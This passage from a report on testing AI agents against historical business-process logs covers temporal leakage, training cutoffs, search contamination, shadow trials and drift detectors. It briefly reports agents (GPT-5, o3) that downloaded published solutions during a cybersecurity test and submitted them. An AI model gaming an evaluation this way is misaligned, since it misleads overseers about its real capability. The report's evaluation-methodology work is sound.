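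The cut could also have produced a shortfall even if the process never changed. Porter and colleagues point out that the log includes the beginning of every order. The first cases to finish were therefore quick ones, and slow cases could appear only later. The later cases were slightly longer, averaging 6.53 events against 6.29 in the earlier ones. If slow orders more often take unusual steps, a table built mainly from quick orders will predict them less well.

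Unfinished cases further complicate the comparison. Porter and colleagues counted 54,582 of 251,463 cases (22%) that had not reached their final step. The two parts of Pal and Bhattacharya's split add up to the whole log, so they kept these cases. For an unfinished order, the "completion date" can only be the date of its latest event. In another competition entry, *Efficient and Compliant Purchase Order Handling*, Gutermuth, Lahann and colleagues found orders from December 2018 whose only event was the creation of the order line. Pal and Bhattacharya's formula counts such an order as completed without human help, because it contains no decision that the agent could get wrong.

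Wrong dates probably had little effect. In a forum post, *Problem with dates on eventlog*, Costa counted seven cases that ended after 2018 and more than 50 that began before that year. Porter and colleagues removed only 271 cases when they filtered out dates outside the expected period.

The prediction is also biased upward, because the agent picks the step with the highest observed share, and a step can have the highest share partly by luck. Suppose two steps are equally likely after a certain state. Either choice will be right 50% of the time. But in 50 past visits, the more common step will have a share of 55.6% on average, so the prediction will be 5.6 points too high on average. With 1,000 visits, the bias is 1.3 points.

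In the full log, 95.4% of events occur in states with at least 1,000 visits, and two steps are rarely exactly tied, so this bias probably explains only a small part of the shortfall. The bias could be larger than these figures suggest because visits to a state are not independent. One order can have up to 429 lines, and clerks may handle them all the same way.

To help separate these causes, the analyst could set aside a random fifth of the earlier cases, build the table from the rest, and compare predicted and realized accuracy on that fifth. If realized accuracy again fell almost four points short, drift would not be needed to explain the original result. If the shortfall disappeared, the cause would have to be a difference between the earlier and later cases, either a change in the process or the larger share of slow orders. Ordering the log by decision date and repeating the test at several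 cuts would help distinguish these two. Pal and Bhattacharya report no random split and only one cut, so nobody can tell from their results how much of the shortfall came from drift.

### What counted as correct

Pal and Bhattacharya counted a step as correct if it was the next one in the log. They acknowledge that this tests how well the agent imitates past work and can't replace a test in live use. The difference matters in this log for several reasons.

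Suppliers, not the company, take some of the steps in the log. "Vendor creates invoice" is one of the six most common activities, so the agent gets credit for guessing when a supplier will send a bill. The agent also has to guess the order of events that have identical timestamps. Pal and Bhattacharya order these events by identification number, but Porter and colleagues note that their true order is unknowable. For most orders, staff may record either the goods or the invoice first, so an agent can follow every rule and still be marked wrong.

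An agent that copies staff can also copy their unnecessary work. When the goods arrive no later than the invoice, nobody needs to remove a payment block. Porter and colleagues found that staff did so anyway in 21% of such cases, and that the median time from order to payment was 91 days with this extra step and 72 without it. An agent that skipped the step would save the company time but score lower on accuracy in the test.

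The test can also be too generous, because an agent that repeated a real violation would get full credit for it. Only 43.7% of completed service orders met Porter and colleagues' definition of compliance, which requires the right sequence of steps and matching amounts, though some of the mismatches may come from how staff entered unit prices.

Evaluators also can't use the log to check whether an agent follows approval rules, because the company removed its approval procedures for orders and payments before releasing the data, as Gutermuth and colleagues explain. If the company's finance department had halved an approval limit during the year, the log might contain no direct record of the change.

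### A counting table and a language model

A more capable agent might do better than the table, partly because it could remember how a case reached its current state. Gutermuth and colleagues trained a neural network on the full sequence of steps in the first 80% of the date-sorted log, and it correctly predicted 91% of the next entries in the remaining 20%. The simulated agent scored 63.7%, but the scores are not directly comparable because the network's score includes the markers that separate cases and covers the whole sequence rather than only the steps an agent would choose without escalating.

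Weytjens and Weber found much less benefit from memory. They fine-tuned language models with up to 4 billion parameters and compared them with a counting rule that uses only the latest activity. The language models beat this rule on two of the seven logs, neither of which was the purchasing log. But Weytjens and Weber had replaced the models' vocabulary with codes for the activities, so the models could not use the meaning of a phrase such as "Remove Payment Block". The models were also much smaller than the ones companies now use as agents, and had no purchasing policy to read.

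Pal and Bhattacharya argue that a richer agent will usually have a larger problem with support, because retrieved documents, tool results and conversation history divide past cases into still smaller groups. This is true of a table that can act only on exact precedents. A language model may handle an unfamiliar combination correctly by applying a written rule, but the company will still have few past cases to check whether it does.

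## Testing language-model agents on past work

The counting table in the previous section contained only the earlier cases, so splitting the log by date was enough to keep the later ones out. For an agent built on a language model, a date split leaves three problems. First, the model may have learned about the test period in training, or the agent may look it up during the test. Second, the agent can change records and take steps that no clerk took, but the log shows only what followed the actions staff took. Third, the tools, data and policies of the test period may no longer exist.

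### Knowledge from the test period

Suppose the invoice company uses month 12 as its temporal holdout and judges each released payment by whether it led to a loss. The company's invoices are private, so they are probably not in the language model's training data. But if the model's training cutoff (the date after which its training data contains little or nothing) is later than month 12, that data may include news that one supplier went bankrupt that month. The model could then escalate this supplier's invoices from the week before the news broke, and the company would count this as good judgment, even though the model will have no such advance notice in month 13.

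Researchers call this look-ahead bias or temporal leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) traces it to later events, which determine both how a test case turns out and what people write about the period. A model can therefore pick up the answer even if the case never appears in its training data. Leakage may be more direct with a public log. The paint company's log and several analyses of it are online, so a language model tested on that log may have been trained on text about the test period.

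Even a faint memory can improve a score considerably. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a memory pulls the model's honest forecast a fraction w of the way toward the true outcome. If the honest forecast would have scored b, the score improves by

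b × w(2 − w)

For example, a 40% forecast made without any memory of the outcome scores 0.36 if the bankruptcy did happen. If some memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. That drop is three quarters of the improvement that perfect recall would bring.

Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of a model on the same news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, with the outcomes removed from one copy's documents. The number of documents per question ranged from zero to 64. The copy trained with the outcomes had a better Brier score than the other copy by about 0.01 on questions with one document and by 0.063 on questions with 64, but it did no better on questions with no documents.

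### Published and measured cutoffs

The simplest protection is a holdout that begins after the model's training cutoff. Developers usually publish this date, but it can be too early or too late for this purpose.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, measured models' cutoffs with 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026. They plotted each model's accuracy by month and fitted a curve that starts at a high level, declines and then stays at a low level. They took the first month at the low level as the cutoff. They repeated the procedure on 1,000 resampled sets of questions to see how much the cutoff depended on the choice of questions.

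| Model | Published cutoff | Measured boundary | Middle 90% of resampled boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

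OpenAI released Sol on 9 July 2026, only about a month after its measured boundary. A company that relied on the published cutoff might have treated March to May as safe for testing. Anthropic gives two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, February 2025 for general and reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the full training data, and a tester needs the later one.

By contrast, Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, measured knowledge cutoffs up to eight months earlier than the published ones. Jia tested 15 models on economic data and counted a model's knowledge as ending when it could no longer recall what happened in the following period. The two studies used different questions and definitions, and a model's knowledge can end at different times for different subjects. For example, Li, Wan and colleagues put Claude Haiku 5.5's cutoff at March 2026 for market prices and August 2026 for economic policy. Measurements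 like these don't establish when a model's knowledge of news about a particular supplier ends.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends the model's release date as the safe limit, since developers rarely change a model's weights after releasing it under a version name. It notes as an exception that the standing instructions for Anthropic's chat service reportedly mentioned the American president's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. The invoice company's engineers could let later information in the same way if they wrote the agent's instructions after reading about month 12.

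If the company's model came out at the end of month 10, the company can use months 11 and 12 as the holdout. If it switches to a model released at the end of month 12, it has no clean cases left. A later section covers whether a new model also ends the certificate. Paleka and colleagues think the best test uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet, but for political forecasts this can take months or years. The invoice company receives 1,000 invoices a month, so it can collect 400 new ones in 12 days and then wait about half a month on average for the clerks' decisions. When cases are frequent and settled quickly, waiting may be easier than proving that old cases are clean.

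Researchers can also rule out look-ahead by training models only on text from before a cutoff date. *DatedGPT* (2026) introduces twelve such models, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. But each has only 1.3 billion parameters, so testing them would teach a company little about the much larger model it would deploy.

Knowing what happened later does not always improve a model's work. Li, Wan and colleagues asked Sol for the quarterly earnings per share of 50 companies. It came within five cents or 10% of the true figure 87% of the time for results published before the boundary where its knowledge began to decline, but only 31% of the time for later results. They then gave it earlier financial statements and asked it to forecast the same earnings. Its forecast errors grew after the boundary, but so did those of an older model that knew neither period, and the two increases did not differ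 significantly. When four models ranked American stocks and funds by expected return, however, their advantage over the older model fell significantly after their boundaries. Some of these comparisons had only three months of data after the boundary.

### Instructions to forget

Testers sometimes tell a model to use only what it could have known on an earlier date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on nine models with 477 forecasting questions. Without the instruction, the models did much better on questions settled before their training cutoffs than on those settled afterwards. An instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48% of this difference. When the models were asked to reason step by step, over 98% of their reasoning contained no reference to later events, but the difference in scores remained, so the written reasoning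 did not help in finding the problem.

Not all of the 52% can be attributed to leaked answers. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorized any outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale relative to a crowd's forecast. A model's background knowledge is more useful for the weeks just after its cutoff than for later months, and a before-and-after comparison cannot distinguish this legitimate advantage from leakage.

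Zhang and Stadie also proved that adding more questions can't solve this. If a model's average Brier score on questions from before its cutoff is 0.10, its score without leakage could be anywhere from 0.10 to 1, the worst possible score. The leak could therefore have lowered the score by anything from 0 to 0.90, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of 0.10 more precise. Similar scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out a leak either, because the leak could offset harder questions before the cutoff.

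Separating background knowledge from memorized outcomes takes outside information, such as a comparable model that could not have been trained on the answers. Performance should decline gradually as background knowledge fades, but drop suddenly at the training cutoff if the model has memorized outcomes. Zhang and Stadie compared four leading models with models from other families and found no significant drop at any of the four models' cutoffs. A closer comparison, between GPT-5.5 and forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made in real time, did show a significant drop of 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). The first comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.11 or more, so it may have missed smaller leaks.

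Removing dates from the test cases can show whether a model is using memorized information about a period. Jia gave models monthly economic data and asked whether markets would rise or fall, once with the date and once without. In all six models from 2026, adding the date made forecasts for crisis months more pessimistic relative to those for calm months. When Jia put a false date on the data, the pessimism matched the false date. The invoice company could run a similar check, but it would have to keep the information that determines which approval limit applies.

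### Searches during the test

An agent whose model was released before the holdout can still find the answers if it has access to the web. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) uses the term in its title for test data that reaches a model this way. The usual defense, limiting the search by date, works badly. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for 393 forecasting questions, filtering for pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. A language model graded the pages and exactly matched human graders on 76% of a sample.

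Some pages had changed since publication, such as a missile database dated 2017 that listed launches through 2023. Old articles had sidebars with new headlines, and some pages displayed the wrong date. Omissions could also reveal answers. For example, a timeline of US-Iran relations up to 2025 listed no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

The researchers then gave a model either clean or leaky pages for 93 questions. Its average Brier score was 0.242 with the clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks. Each question had at least one page that revealed the answer, so the difference measures the effect of leaks on the score where they exist, not the average effect across all questions.

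An agent can look up answers without a search tool. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes agents that took a 40-task cybersecurity test. GPT-5 used a command-line program to download a published solution, then submitted the answer it contained. CAISI found three such cases with GPT-5 and one with o3, another OpenAI model.

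A safer method is to let the agent search only a stored archive. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) built one from 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments and used it to test forecasts on 216 prediction-market questions. The database returns only items created before the test date, so the restriction doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Eight of nine models forecast better with the archive than without it. The best result was a drop in Brier score from 0.234 to 0.179. The researchers selected questions that the archive covered well, so the benefit may be smaller on others.

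The invoice company needs the same control over its own documents. If the agent searches the current policy folder while handling an invoice from month 9, it will find the €5,000 limit, which took effect later, and lower its score by escalating a €7,000 invoice that clerks correctly released.

### Actions that staff did not take

In the invoice example so far, each case needed one decision, and a rule determined the correct one. Suppose the company extends the agent's operating boundary to invoices that don't match their deliveries. In one past case, a supplier billed for 40 boxes, but the warehouse had recorded 38. The clerk emailed the supplier, who sent a corrected invoice four days later. Tested on this case, the agent instead asks the warehouse to recount, which may be the better choice if the other two boxes are on a different shelf. But nobody recounted the boxes at the time, so the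 log can't show what would have happened.

A replay test gives the agent the recorded events and compares its next action with the clerk's. It would mark the recount as wrong and then show the agent a corrected invoice, sent in reply to an email the agent never wrote. The test of the copying agent in the previous section had the same limitation.

If clerks have handled similar cases in different ways, an analyst can estimate how well the agent's choice would work. Suppose that in 100 cases of this kind, clerks emailed the supplier 90 times and asked for a recount 10 times. They settled 45 of the first group within a week and 8 of the second. An agent that always asks for a recount agrees with the clerks only 10% of the time. To estimate its rate of success, the analyst keeps the cases where the clerk did what the agent would have done and gives more weight to rare actions:

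V = (1/n) × [sum of r_i / q(a_i | x_i) over cases where a_i = f(x_i)]

Here x_i describes case i, a_i is the clerk's action, and f(x_i) is the agent's action. The outcome r_i is 1 if the clerk settled the case within a week and 0 otherwise, and q(a_i | x_i) is the probability that a clerk takes that action in such a case. Each of the 8 successes has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, so V is 80/100, or 80%. An agent that disagrees with staff in 90% of cases may therefore do better than staff.

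With only ten recounts, however, the estimate's 95% interval runs from about 49% to 94%. Clerks may also have asked for a recount only when they already suspected a counting error, in which case recounts would succeed less often in other cases. If no clerk has ever taken an action, q is zero and the log contains no evidence about that action's results. Longer cases provide even less evidence because the agent and clerk must agree at every step. If they have an even chance of agreeing at each of five steps, they agree throughout in only about one case in 32.

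Testers can avoid some false errors by grading results instead of steps. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) call it brittle to require a fixed sequence of tools, because several sequences may produce the same result. They instead check whether the agent has obtained the facts it needs at each stage. The invoice company could check that the right supplier received the right amount once, with any necessary approval. But the agent can't reach a result without a supplier and a warehouse that respond to its actions.

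### Simulators, reviewers and silent trials

In a simulator, programs stand in for the supplier, the warehouse and the payment system. The company can run one case a hundred times, or see what happens when the agent pays a fraudulent invoice, without losing money. The results depend on how realistically the programs respond. If the simulated supplier always replies honestly within a day, the test can't show how the agent handles a supplier who lies or doesn't reply. The company can base simulated email replies on real replies to the thousands of emails its clerks have sent, but if nobody has ever asked the warehouse for a recount, the developer has to guess how it would respond.

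Expert reviewers can recognize a sound action that doesn't appear in the log. If the agent and the clerk disagree on 32 of 400 invoices, two purchasing specialists could read all 32. They should see both actions without learning which came from the agent or how the case ended, since a good outcome can make a careless decision look wise. They should also read a random sample of the agreements. Staff at the paint company often removed payment blocks unnecessarily, and an agent that copied this habit would match the log. Reviewers can judge whether a recount was reasonable, but not whether it would have found the boxes. They may also differ in strictness, as the reviewers of micro1's job interviews did.

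In a silent trial, often called shadow mode, the agent receives live invoices at the same time as staff. It records what it would do, but only the staff's actions take effect. This avoids several of the problems with old cases, because nobody yet knows the outcomes and the agent works with current data, policies and tools. In a month, the company collects 1,000 cases. If the agent makes no serious error in any of them, the 95% upper limit on its rate of serious errors is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%, provided the cases are independent and the work stays the same.

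The agent's actions still have no consequences in a silent trial. If it proposes a recount, the warehouse never receives the request, and the case then follows the clerk's path. The trial therefore gives good evidence about single decisions but weak evidence about long cases. Staff should not see the agent's proposal before they decide, because they might adopt it and raise the agreement rate. The trial also cannot show how suppliers would respond to the agent, or whether managers would review its escalations carefully if there were many. The company can learn these things only by letting the agent act, at first on a small share of cases or with a person approving each step.

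### Restoring an environment as of a date

Replaying an invoice from month 3 on today's systems also gives misleading results. The delivery is now complete, the supplier may have a new bank account, and the policy folder contains the new limit. The tester has to restore all of these to their state on the day of the decision.

*ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) shows how to test agents on past work when a system keeps a full history. It simulates a company that manages software licenses, with a data warehouse, a database of current users and licenses, an online service and a set of contracts. Every change goes into a ledger of 56,370 events, which nobody can edit afterwards. The software rebuilds all four sources as they stood on a chosen date by applying the events up to then. It also calculates the correct answers from the ledger, so a fault in a rebuilt source can't change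 them.

With the ledger, evaluators can distinguish errors caused by old data from errors in reasoning. Suppose a department has 40 licenses on Monday and 38 on Wednesday. Asked on Wednesday how many licenses the department has, an agent that reads Monday's copy of the data answers 40. This is a freshness error, because the answer was correct when the system copied the data. An answer of 45 would be a reasoning error, because it was wrong on both days. Freshness errors can be fixed by updating the data more often, while reasoning errors may require a change to the agent.

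Singh and colleagues expected freshness errors to increase with the time since the system first copied its data. With 180 questions, they found 7 errors after one day, 4 after 14 days and 4 after 28. They then realized that their main variable could hardly affect the result. The system refreshed license assignments every day and prices every week, so these copies were equally fresh however long ago the system had made the first one. Only contract terms, with a 30-day schedule, kept aging throughout the test, and they rarely changed. When the researchers switched the refreshes off, the expected effect appeared:

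| Freshness errors in 180 questions | Data first copied 1 day earlier | Data first copied 28 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled refreshes on | 7 | 4 |
| Scheduled refreshes off | 7 | 45 |

They recommend varying the refresh schedule instead and comparing it with how often each kind of data changes. Both affect how likely a copy is to be out of date. If a price changes at random once every 50 days on average, the probability that a copy *a* days old is out of date is 1 − e^(−*a*/50), which is about 10% after 5 days and 44% after 29.

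The experiment used one model and invented data, so it doesn't support a general estimate of how often agents give outdated answers. But its mistake is easy to repeat. If the invoice company tested its agent with policy documents of different ages, but the agent fetched the latest version every morning, the age of the original copies would make no difference.

Few companies have a ledger this complete, and past values can't be recovered from tables that hold only current ones. The invoice company could start saving a daily copy of its supplier records, policies and tool descriptions, which would make future tests possible but would not recover the data from month 3.

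### Environments that change between versions

Testing an agent in a restored past environment can't show how it would handle tools that don't exist yet. Li, Xie and colleagues built software called ProEvolve that generates changed versions of an environment. It represents the environment as a network of data fields connected by tools. A program edits the network, and ProEvolve updates the tools, data and tests to match. For example, a shop that adds payment by installments needs new customer data, eligibility rules and checkout tools that work together.

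Each sequence has four versions. The first is the original, the second adds a capability, the third adds shortcuts to existing information, and the fourth removes some tools or data. From an online shop with 51 tools, the researchers generated 50 sequences, or 200 versions, with 3,000 tasks. A smaller trial with airline booking produced 20 versions and 300 tasks. They then tested five models from 2025 on the shop. The table gives the share of task stages that each completed:

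| Model | Original | Capability added | Shortcuts added | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Every model scored 0.03 to 0.32 lower after the removals than in the version just before them. GPT-5 averaged 20.6 tool calls per task in the last version, up from 8.1 in the original, partly because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. Giving the models a record of their work on earlier versions usually reduced tool calls but often lowered success too, because some of what they had learned was out of date.

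Because Li, Xie and colleagues generated new tasks for each version, they go too far in attributing the differences between versions to particular changes. GPT-5's higher score after the shortcuts could come from the shortcuts, easier tasks, or both. To isolate the effect of a tool change, a company should run the agent before and after the change on the same set of tasks, all of them possible in both versions.

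About 4% of ProEvolve's shop versions and 13% of its airline versions also had errors in the tools, which the researchers filtered out before the next step. The changes cover tools and data but not policies, which the researchers leave to future work, so these tests would not include a lower approval limit.

### Facts that change during a task

A fact can also change between the moment an agent reads it and the moment it acts. If the finance department lowers the approval limit at noon, an agent that read the policy at 11:55 may release a €7,000 payment at 12:05 under the old limit. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated workplace. After the application shows the agent a value, the software changes that value at a later step without announcing it, but the agent can recheck the source. The researchers grade the final booking or payment the agent records, so an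 agent that never rechecks can pass if it gets the right result.

In the first experiment, the agent had to book a clinic appointment that suited a person's email, calendar and location, and the clinic moved the session during the task. In the second, it had to approve an insurance claim after the policy's limit had changed. The correct amount was

approved amount = min(claim − deductible, current limit)

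For a claim of €900 with a €100 deductible, a fall in the limit from €1,000 to €600 lowers the correct payment from €800 to €600. The researchers varied what the agent saw just before its final action:

| Task | Model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link to the source | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic booking | Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance claim | Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | not tested | 10 of 10 |
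| Insurance claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance claim | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | not tested | 5 of 10 |

Without help, Opus 5 failed every clinic task and passed every insurance task. It looked up the insurance policy again in all ten unaided cases, but in the clinic task it followed the link in the reminder only once in 16 attempts. The instructions may explain part of the difference, because the insurance task referred to the policy in force at the time of approval and the clinic task had no similar hint.

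Each task ran under every condition, so the researchers compared results in pairs. Their test ignores pairs with the same result in both conditions. If all k remaining pairs favor one condition, the probability of a result at least this one-sided by chance is

p = 2 × (1/2)^k

For the clinic, showing the location beat the reminder in 13 pairs and never did worse (p = 0.0002). After correction for the study's 12 tests, p is 0.003, which is still strong evidence. Sonnet 5's eight pairs give p = 0.008, but the same correction raises this to 0.078, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers had planned a separate test for each model in advance, and Sonnet 5 passed its test. They chose the 12-test correction only after seeing the insurance results. Gemini's five pairs all favored showing the location, but five pairs are too few to reach 0.05 (p = 0.0625).

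These figures don't measure how much harm the change itself did, because the value changed in both halves of every pair. Showing the new location also saved the agent the steps of finding it, which mattered because it had only 48 actions. The insurance results also don't rank the models, because each condition had only one run and the models were connected to the software in different ways. They do suggest that the invoice company could take the simple precaution of displaying the current limit on the screen where the agent releases a payment, and then test whether this helps.

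Kadu and colleagues also tested their grading software by asking an AI agent from another developer to create faulty records of test runs, for example with events in the wrong order. The software caught 25 of 39 and accepted 12 as clean, although the researchers dispute some of the agent's answers about which records were faulty. During development they had found 11 defects in their own system, 7 of which had affected runs they had already scored. A company that builds this kind of test should plant known errors in its records and check that the grader finds them before using the scores to approve an agent.

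## Detecting that a process has changed

Once the agent is at work, the company needs to notice when its process changes from the one it tested. Drift detectors are programs that look for such changes. A more sensitive detector reacts sooner but raises more false alarms. Any detector can find only the changes that affect the data it receives.

| Signal | What the detector calculates | When it alarms | What it can miss |
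|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as amounts and currencies | How recent cases differ from older ones | The difference is too large for chance | A new rule for the same kinds of cases |
| Sequences of steps in the event log | How often each sequence occurs, or how well recent cases fit a model of the process | The difference persists | New rules or data that leave the steps alone |
| Errors in reviewed cases | The recent error rate | The rate passes a set limit | Small increases, if reviewers check few cases |
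| Known dependencies, such as an approval limit | Whether each fact the agent relies on still holds | A fact has changed | Anything nobody wrote down |

### Comparing inputs

The simplest input test compares two windows, an older group of cases and a newer one. Suppose each window holds 200 invoices, about six days' work for the invoice company. The older window has 10 invoices in foreign currency and the newer one has 50. If nothing had changed, each window would be expected to have about 30. The chi-square test adds up the differences between observed counts O and expected counts E:

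χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The sum over both windows and both types of invoice is 31.4. In a stable process, it would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the detector raises an alarm. The detector needs no reviewers because it doesn't use the correct action.

The test measures only whether the inputs changed, so it can raise an alarm when the agent's accuracy has barely changed. With windows of 1,000 invoices, a rise in the foreign share from 5% to 7.5% would also set off the alarm (χ² = 5.3). If the agent is right on 99% of euro invoices and 80% of foreign ones, as in the earlier example, this rise lowers its accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Testing many fields also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 unrelated fields, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

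The new approval limit, by contrast, causes many errors but leaves the inputs unchanged, so an input test cannot detect it. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) measured this weakness in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* by introducing known changes into seven real datasets. They scored detectors by F1, which here combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of changes found. ABCD(X), a detector that uses only inputs, scored 0.98 when the researchers rearranged the input fields and 0 when they changed the correct answers for one class of cases.

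It also scored only 0.02 when they removed every case with an above-median value in one field, even though this changes the inputs. A detector that checks all the fields together may have trouble detecting a shift in just one.

### Comparing sequences of steps

An event log allows a similar comparison of the steps that staff take. *Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces*, by Maaradji, Dumas and colleagues, presents a detector that reads finished cases in order and does the following after each one:

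1. It finds pairs of activities that directly follow each other in both orders and treats them as parallel. If staff record the goods first in some cases and the invoice first in others, both orders count as the same sequence, which the researchers call a run.
2. It places the latest *w* cases in a detection window and the *w* cases before them in a reference window.
3. It counts each distinct run in both windows and applies the chi-square test to the counts.
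4. It reports a change only if the test's p-value stays below 0.05 for a set number of successive cases. The researchers got the best results for sudden changes with about *w*/3.
5. It adjusts the window size, multiplying it by the number of distinct runs in the new pair of windows and dividing by the number in the previous pair. A more varied process therefore gets larger windows.

The fourth step is essential because the detector runs a new test for every case. At 1,000 cases a month, a stable process would produce a p-value below 0.05 about 50 times a month by chance.

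Maaradji and colleagues tested the detector on 72 artificial logs of a loan process with 15 activities. Each log contained nine sudden changes, such as a skipped step, two swapped steps or a combination of several changes. With fixed windows of at least 75 cases, the F1 score was above 0.9 and the detector needed fewer than 40 cases after a change to find it. With fixed windows of 25 cases, the score was 0.45 and the delay was 110 cases. When the window started at 25 cases but could change size, the score rose to 0.85 and the delay fell to 28 cases.

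For the invoice company, 40 cases is little more than a day's volume. The wait would be longer than that because the detector reads only finished cases, and an invoice takes half a month on average to finish.

The researchers also ran the detector on 4,509 motor insurance claims from an Australian insurer. It found three changes, which an analyst at the company matched to one major and two minor releases of the claims software. An older method found none. This is useful evidence that the alarms can correspond to real events, but the analyst already had the detector's dates when looking for explanations. Without a full list of changes, the researchers could not count the ones the detector missed. They also chose the persistence filter's length using some of the artificial logs on which they reported results.

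The detector had more trouble with changes in how often cases take existing routes. It raised many false alarms on these with windows of 100, but windows of 200 brought the F-score to 0.98. The approval limit causes this kind of change, since it adds no new steps and only sends more invoices to managers. Suppose the share that clerks escalate rises from 10% to 20%. With windows of 100, the expected counts are 10 and 20, which give a p-value of 0.048. That is barely below the threshold, and the p-value would have to stay below it for about 33 cases in a row. With windows of 200, the same shares give a p-value of 0.005.

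If the agent now makes these decisions and keeps following the old limit, the share of escalations doesn't change. The process then looks stable in the log because the agent has failed to adapt.

### Detecting gradual change

Maaradji and colleagues detect a gradual change by looking for two sudden ones, at its beginning and end. They then test whether the cases between these points could be a mixture of the old and new behavior:

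H_between ≈ x × H_before + y × H_after

Each H is a count of the runs in one period, and a program chooses the weights x and y that fit best. If the chi-square test cannot rule out the mixture, the detector treats the two changes as one gradual change. On 18 artificial logs, the F-score was about 0.8 for most kinds of change, and the detection delay was around 100 cases. In a second insurance log, the detector found a single gradual change, which the analyst identified as the staged trial of a policy that sent customers to the insurer's preferred repairers.

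Another method, conformance checking, builds a model of the process from older cases and measures how well new cases agree with it. The two measures are fitness and precision. Fitness is the share of recent cases that the model could have produced. Precision falls when the model allows behavior that recent cases don't show. Gallego-Fontenla, Vidal and Lama (2019), in *A Conformance Checking-based Approach for Drift Detection in Business Processes*, explained why a detector needs both. If staff used to record goods and invoices in either order and now always record the goods first, every new case still fits the old model, so only precision falls. If the change goes the other way, some new cases don't fit, so fitness falls.

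Their later detector, CRIER, uses the two measures to find the start and end of a gradual change. Gallego-Fontenla and colleagues illustrate it with windows of four cases:

| Cases | Sequence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | ABCD | Fitness and precision are both 1 |
| 9–16 | ABDC and ABCD alternate | Fitness falls to 0.75 at case 9 and 0.5 at case 11 |
| 17 onward | ABDC | Precision falls to 0.66 at case 20 |

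CRIER confirms the first change at case 12 and builds a new model that allows both sequences. At case 23, it confirms that the old sequence has disappeared and dates its end to case 17. In longer logs, it fits a line to the recent values of each measure and checks whether the slope is significant.

On 120 artificial logs, CRIER's average F-score depended strongly on how the new version of the process replaced the old one. It was 0.97 when the new version's share grew linearly over 100 or 200 cases, and 0.65 when that growth took 1,000 cases. It was perfect when the two versions had equal shares throughout the transition, but 0.46 when the new version took over within 14 cases.

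Gallego-Fontenla and colleagues report much better scores for CRIER than for Maaradji and colleagues' detector, but they ran the older detector with a fixed window and without combining parallel steps, both of which its developers had found less accurate. The delays are not comparable either, because CRIER's delay is the distance between the true start of a change and the start that the program later reports. In the example, this distance is zero, although the program could not report the change until three cases later.

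CRIER also does not account for how often cases follow each permitted route. If staff already escalated some invoices, doubling the share they escalate leaves fitness and precision unchanged. CRIER would therefore miss the effect of the approval limit and most of the shift from resolving tickets to waiting at the Italian help desk. The logs used to test CRIER included only changes that introduced new behavior.

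Comparisons of process-drift detectors have not found one that works best overall. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Process Concept Drift Detection*, Adams, Pitsch and colleagues (2023) found that none of the techniques they implemented worked well on every evaluation goal. In *Machine learning-based detection of concept drift in business processes*, Kraus and van der Aa (2025) turned event logs into images that show how a process develops over time, then trained a computer-vision model to find changes in them. They report better accuracy than existing methods, less sensitivity to noise, and coverage of more types of drift. Their approach depends on a generator that produces logs with known changes, so a company would still need to check whether its own changes resemble the generated ones.

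### Watching the error rate

Errors show most directly whether a change has hurt the agent, but someone has to determine the correct action first. Suppose the agent normally makes errors on 5% of invoices. Each week, reviewers check a random sample of n cases, and the company raises an alarm if the error rate is more than three standard errors above normal:

error rate > 0.05 + 3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / n)

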